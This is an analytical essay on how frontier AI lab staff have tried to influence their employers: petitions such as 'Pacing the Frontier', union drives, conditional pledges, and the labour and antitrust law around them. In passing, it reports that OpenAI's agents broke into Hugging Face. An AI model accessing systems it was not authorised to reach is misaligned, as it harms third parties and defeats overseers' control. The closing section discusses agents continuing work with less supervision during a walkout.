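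The number of employees threatening to resign was almost enough by itself to decide the outcome, because the board would have had almost nobody left to run the company. The staff also acted before a new chief executive could establish any authority. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered Altman a new research group and promised jobs to anyone who followed him. Most people who threaten to resign risk their income, but these employees could expect to do similar work for a richer employer.

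The employees who signed the letter also had a financial reason to want Altman back. OpenAI was arranging a tender offer that valued the company at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. Any of them could have signed out of loyalty to Altman, fear for their savings, or both, and the letter doesn't show which.

Most of these advantages would disappear if staff demanded that OpenAI cancel a dangerous model. Their shares would probably lose value if they won, and investors would oppose them. A rival might hire those who left, but it would have them build a similar model. Staff would also disagree about whether the model was dangerous, whereas in 2023 nearly all of them wanted their chief executive back. The 2023 revolt weakened a possible check on the company, since OpenAI's directors had a duty to put its mission ahead of profit. But the board never publicly tied the dismissal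 to a particular safety decision, so staff weren't opposing safety by signing the letter.

The labs have also grown. To match the proportion who signed in 2023, organisers at Anthropic would have needed about 4,800 signatures in September 2026.

### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier*, the largest joint statement by lab staff on the danger of AI, appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. It warns that automated AI research could speed up progress "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". It also argues that no company or country can easily slow down alone, and that the world lacks the means to coordinate a slowdown.

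The signatories' only request is that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" that the world would need to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Such tools might include ways to verify that a rival has slowed down. They don't ask any company to slow down now. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

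The statement had more than 1,000 signatures when it appeared, so the organisers must have collected most of them privately. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. The copy of the list that akrolsmir saved on the first day has 1,134 signatures (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). The count had reached 1,324 by 2 August, according to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison.

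Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of his co-founders signed. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen, also signed, as did Meta AI's chief scientist and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Altman isn't among the senior signatories that news reports name, but OpenAI endorsed the statement and said that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. Anthropic said it supported the statement and pointed to its own research on AI that improves itself. Meta declined to comment and Google didn't immediately respond, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*.

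Andrew Trask used staff numbers from LinkedIn to estimate what share of each company's employees had signed the open letter by the evening of 28 July. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces his figures.

| Employer | Share who signed | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) | Signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 5,600 | 546 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 10,500 | 350 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 10,200 | 199 |

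LinkedIn's employee counts rely on what people write about themselves, and its count for Anthropic is too high. The company's share filing gives 5,300 employees two months later, after fast growth, so probably more than 10% of its employees had signed. The count for OpenAI may also be too high. The share for Google DeepMind is overstated, because the 199 signatures come from all of Google, including at least one from its cloud business. The list had 62 signatures from Meta, but there is no good figure for how many people there work on frontier models. thezvi noticed that xAI was conspicuously missing from the list.

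The percentages measure how many people signed, and far more could have agreed. Some employees may not have seen the statement before it appeared, and others avoid petitions. But some who signed had serious doubts. The Decoder reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but prefers a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. Micah Carroll of OpenAI, who also signed, was far more open to slowing down, and wrote that the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development.

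The wording made that possible. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that phrases such as "address emerging risks" could mean either today's security problems or the end of humanity. thezvi agrees that the ambiguity was deliberate but defends it, because a blunter text would have had fewer signatories, and less senior ones. That seems right as a tactic, but the ambiguity also means that nobody can cite the 1,324 signatures as support for anything stronger than preparation.

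The results so far are modest. The two endorsements came almost immediately, and Altman told reporters he had talked with White House officials about the need to pace AI. In September, CBS News reported that President Trump and Chinese President Xi Jinping had agreed to set up an AI safety channel. Governments could use such a channel to discuss pacing, but it isn't a tool for slowing development or checking that others have slowed. The US government doesn't appear to have announced an effort to build such a tool.

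### When leaders sign too

The head of Anthropic signed this petition, although petitions normally put pressure on the people in charge. On 4 June, nearly eight weeks earlier, the company had called for a globally coordinated way to pause. Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. At those two companies, the petition mostly supported what the leadership already wanted from Washington, and it required nothing of the companies because it called on others to act.

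A more cynical reading, that executives used their staff to shift responsibility to the government, is hard to square with what Pachocki wrote. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him as writing that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes. But the employees' statement gives a reluctant company an excuse to wait, because it describes slowing down as hard for anyone to do alone. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder now at Thinking Machines, seems to have anticipated this, as he said in his comment that he would like the labs to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

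The statement may still give employees some leverage later. If a company that endorsed it lobbies against a law to build these tools, its staff can cite the endorsement when they object. At Google and Meta, which hadn't endorsed the statement when it appeared, employees who signed may have put a little pressure on leadership from the start.

Leaders' signatures also make it safer for others to sign, though 267 of the first 1,134 signatories still withheld their names. Among those who gave their names, Jacob Coxon of Anthropic and three Google researchers, Bilal Chughtai, Josh Engels and Sofia Liguori, have since resigned, and OpenAI has fired Jasmine Wang. For them the petition didn't replace stronger action, and it doesn't seem to have satisfied them.

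### We Will Not Be Divided

An earlier letter asked companies to refuse some military uses of their models. In February 2026, the Pentagon wanted AI companies to accept fewer limits on military use, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Employees of Google and OpenAI then published *We Will Not Be Divided*, which asked their own leaders to refuse these uses too.

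The letter accused officials of playing the companies off against one another. "That strategy only works if none of us know where the others stand," it argued, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. Nearly a thousand people signed it, almost as many as later signed *Pacing the Frontier* on its first day.

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon within days. Altman said the contract respected limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, but after widespread criticism, including from its staff, the company soon strengthened the wording on surveillance. Google later agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose", and xAI made a similar deal, according to Fortune (2026). More than 600 Google employees also signed a protest letter. Google maintains that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous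 weapons without appropriate human oversight. But because its contract allows any lawful purpose, the company depends on the law to rule those uses out.

Anthropic kept refusing, as its leaders already wanted to. The two letters had similar numbers of signatures but very different receptions, and in each case the companies did roughly what their executives preferred. The revised wording at OpenAI is the best evidence that the February letter achieved anything, but the staff were far from the only people pushing for that change.

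In 2018 thousands of Google employees petitioned against Project Maven, in which Google's AI analysed drone footage for the Pentagon. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped the promise in 2025. Union organisers at Google DeepMind, writing for ZNetwork, say the company did so without any input from the lab's safety and responsibility team. Employees can win a promise with a petition, but they need a lasting organisation to hold the company to it.

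### Groups that outlast a letter

The Coalition of Concerned AI Staff is one attempt at such an organisation. Pamela Mishkin, formerly of OpenAI, announced it on 10 September 2026, two days after Coxon resigned. It began as a private side project and aims to help workers collectively "hold a company to its safety commitments", according to The Irish Times. This is useful because an employee who knows about a breach may not know whether colleagues would support a complaint. But the coalition doesn't seem to have published a membership figure, a demand or a result since the announcement. It might be working privately, or it might have become another group chat among AI workers.

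In May 2026, staff at Google DeepMind in London asked the company to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. Their campaign is mainly about military work. Google declined on 20 May but agreed to talks through a public mediation body, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026).

John Chadfield of the CWU said managers had left the talks to the human resources department, which treated them as a "box-ticking exercise". Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), citing WIRED, reports that the unions applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that can order a ballot. Google DeepMind said it had listened to both supporters and opponents of the union and acted in good faith.

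*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that by 1 December a vote on union recognition was coming "soon". The unions need more votes for than against, and the organisers hope that over half the eligible staff will take part. Steinhorn puts the number of staff at 1,200, while Bot Mutiny gives about 1,000.

The organisers want a right to refuse projects on ethical grounds, such as technology that would let armies automate killing. DeepMind argues that a union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holidays, which is largely correct under British law. When the committee forces recognition on an employer, the union gains a right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but anything else needs the employer's agreement. A union that won the ballot would still have to persuade Google to discuss military contracts or safety tests. It could press for this at regular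 meetings with the company, and its members could vote to strike. British law protects strikes over issues such as working conditions and the allocation of work, so the union would have to frame a dispute about a dangerous model in those terms.

The campaign may already have helped to win one change. Sofia Liguori took part in it before she resigned over DeepMind's military contracts. She then published her employment agreement, which barred researchers from ever criticising DeepMind. The company is now considering amending the clause in existing contracts, according to Steinhorn, whose article openly sides with the organisers. The publicity from Liguori's disclosure probably had more influence than the union, but managers may also have wanted to avoid a dispute before a ballot.

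Another union, Prospect, has agreements that let it recruit at Google and Meta in Britain but don't oblige either company to bargain with it. ITPro's *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win* describes the Google deal, which lets Prospect hold meetings at the company's offices and contact staff. It covers about 7,000 employees but not DeepMind's, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. The similar agreement at Meta covers 5,000 people. New British rules on union access took effect on 30 October.

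No union has won recognition at an American frontier lab. The Alphabet Workers Union accepts Google staff in the United States, but the company doesn't bargain with it. Only 3.7% of American workers in computing and mathematics belong to a union, according to official figures that Steinhorn cites. Good pay and shares make unions less appealing, and workers who want a say over safety may not think of a union as the way to get it. A DeepMind employee told Steinhorn that American colleagues worry more about extinction than about military contracts, and that some people at Anthropic have begun to support organising.

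### Why people who agree stay silent

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter explained how a crowd can stay quiet even when nearly everyone in it is willing to act. He assumed that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero will act alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 will wait until 50 others have acted.

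Suppose 100 employees each have a different threshold, from 0 to 99. The employee with a threshold of 0 speaks up first. The employee with a threshold of 1 then joins, and now that two people have spoken, so does the employee with a threshold of 2. This continues until all 100 have spoken.

If one threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first person still speaks, but nobody follows because everyone else is waiting for at least two others. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the protest has shrunk from 100 people to one. An executive who sees the lone protester might conclude that the other 99 are content, when they are almost exactly as willing to protest as the group in which everyone did.

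The model assumes that people can see how many others have acted and care only about the number. Real employees also care who the others are, and a respected colleague may count for more than 20 strangers. In a compartmentalised company, they may not know how many have objected. Still, the model helps explain why Coxon's posts could prompt several colleagues to speak within days. They didn't have to learn anything new about AI to change their minds about speaking, because they would no longer be doing it alone.

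It also helps explain the employee letter of November 2023. Microsoft's offer made signing less risky, which lowered thresholds throughout the company, and prominent colleagues signed early. Once several hundred names were on the letter, those who had not signed stood out. The pressure to sign can make a movement look more united than it is, so a very high count isn't a reliable measure of private opinion either.

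A company can use the same mechanism to deter many employees from speaking out by punishing only a few. If OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October made the next likely critic a little more cautious, it could also have silenced dozens of others who were waiting for that person to go first.

### Pledges that bind only if others join

With a conditional pledge, no employee has to act first. Each person promises to act, but only once a stated number of others have made the same promise.

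The second group of 100, in which only one person would speak, could be asked to sign a secret pledge that takes effect at 50 signatures. Anyone with a threshold of 49 or less can safely sign, because at least 49 others will speak at the same time. Exactly 50 people have thresholds that low, so the pledge takes effect. The person with a threshold of 50 then joins them, followed by the person with a threshold of 51, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

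*Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal on the forum LessWrong, applies this idea to the labs. It starts with a survey of the conditions under which researchers would be willing to stop work that makes AI more capable. They would then pledge to stop once enough others had agreed. A participant could take leave, walk out, or come to the office and work only on safety. A website would verify names and employers but keep the names secret until the pledge took effect. It would publish running totals for each lab without naming the labs.

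Even a pledge that never took effect could show how many people would be prepared to stop work under the right conditions, which no petition has measured. But a low total would discourage others and reassure executives, and if the list of signers leaked, every employer would know whom to watch. If the conditions were met, nobody could force signers to keep their word, and those with a large block of shares about to vest would be the hardest to hold to it.

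The number of signatures needed is also hard to choose. If it's too low, the walkout will be too small to matter and participants may lose their jobs for nothing, while a very high number might never be reached. A single total for the whole industry might be met mostly by employees of the most cautious lab, and their walkout would give its rivals the lead. A better pledge would require a minimum number of signatures at each leading lab.

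No group of frontier lab staff is publicly known to have made such a pledge. The November 2023 letter came close, since its signatories threatened to resign unless the board met their demands. But the letter made their names public at once, and their threat didn't depend on how many others signed.

### What American labour law protects

Employees who organise a petition or a walkout in the United States may have legal protection even without a union. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection", which generally means acting together over pay or working conditions. If a company fires employees for this, the National Labor Relations Board can order it to rehire them and pay their lost wages, but the Board can't impose a fine.

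The Act doesn't cover supervisors, whom it defines as people who can use their own judgement to hire, discipline or direct other employees, or effectively recommend such decisions. It also excludes independent contractors, and courts have excluded managers who set company policy. As a result, the Act doesn't cover many of the people whose signatures would make a letter most influential. A researcher who leads a safety team may be a supervisor, depending on their actual authority rather than their job title. Directing AI agents shouldn't make anyone a supervisor, because the definition refers to authority over other employees.

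It is doubtful whether the Act protects letters about public safety. In *Eastex v. NLRB* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the Act can protect employees who appeal to the public or to legislators about issues beyond their own workplace, but not if the link to their interests as employees is too weak. In 2004 the labour board ruled that the Act didn't protect two workers at the Orchard Park nursing home who had called a state hotline about excessive heat, because it found that they had called out of concern for the patients and not about their own working conditions.

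By that reasoning, an employee fired for signing *Pacing the Frontier* might have a weak case, since the statement doesn't mention working conditions. The Right to Warn letter had a better claim because it demanded protection from retaliation and an end to contracts that silence staff. Organisers can strengthen their case by connecting the danger to their working conditions. For instance, evaluators could object that a one-week test schedule leaves them with impossible hours and the blame for anything they miss.

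In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who had handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their station's programmes without mentioning their pay dispute. Lab staff who call their employer's model dangerous without mentioning their own working conditions risk the same result.

The LessWrong proposal has a further legal problem. The labour board generally protects employees who stop work completely over their working conditions, but not those who stay on the payroll and refuse part of their duties. So employees who keep the pledge in what seems the gentlest way, by coming to the office and working only on safety, could be the easiest to punish.

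### The antitrust problem

If staff persuade their leaders that the whole industry should slow down, the leaders may reply that they can't legally agree to it. Two people with knowledge of the matter said the companies feared antitrust trouble if they agreed on a break, according to an article in The Irish Times. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, also listed antitrust among the difficulties.

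The fear of antitrust liability is reasonable, because the Sherman Act forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a deal to delay better products can look like a deal to limit supply. Good motives may not help. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

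Antitrust law still leaves companies several options. They can develop common safety standards, although a standard that amounted to a production limit would attract scrutiny. They can jointly ask the government to impose a slowdown, because the law generally protects such petitions, even from competitors. *Pacing the Frontier* takes this approach. Any company can also pause on its own. So a lab can reasonably cite antitrust law when employees want it to make a private deal with other labs, but not when they ask it to delay its own next model.

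Workers have some exemptions from antitrust law because Congress didn't want courts to treat every strike as a conspiracy. Employees of several labs who stopped work together would therefore probably be safer from antitrust liability than executives who agreed to stop. The employees could lose their exemption if they coordinated with the companies, and a court might not consider a dispute about the risk of extinction a labour dispute.

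### Automation and the threat to quit

A walkout works because the company can't do without the people who leave. The DeepMind organisers think they have this advantage now. They told Steinhorn that their skills are scarce and that the company worries so much about losing people that it hasn't made layoffs in years. They also said staff should form a union before managers can claim that AI has made them replaceable. Liguori said that AI companies "cannot afford strikes", but that a strike wasn't close.

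AI systems already do some of the labs' work and could continue during a walkout, so a walkout would disrupt less as their share grows. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic wrote that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. That figure was for August, up from below 1% in February. Suppose 60 members of a team of 100 walk out, and everyone on the team contributes equally. Without AI, the team would keep 40% of its output. If Claude led 26% of the work and carried on as before, the team would keep about 56%. If Claude led 80%, the team would keep 88%.

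This calculation probably makes staff look more replaceable than they are. Claude does its 26% under human supervision, so some of that work would stop if the supervisors left. The remaining 74% may include the decisions that everything else depends on, such as which experiments to run and whether to believe the results. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, and "leads" is a matter of judgement. The company was about to sell shares when it published the figure, and investors would have liked the trend. Even if the 26% figure is wrong, a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss as noise.

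Automation could even give more bargaining power to the few people a lab still needs. A strike by the only 20 engineers who know how to run a training system might do more damage than one by 500 people whose work AI agents can take over, and a group of 20 is easier to organise. But these engineers would probably be senior, well paid and close to the leadership, and some would be supervisors without protection under labour law.

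A lab might also respond to a walkout by letting its AI agents continue with less supervision. The employees most likely to walk out over safety are often the ones who check the agents' work, so a badly planned protest could stop the checks while the research continues. Organisers could reduce that risk by asking the people who monitor models to keep working while those who train them stop.
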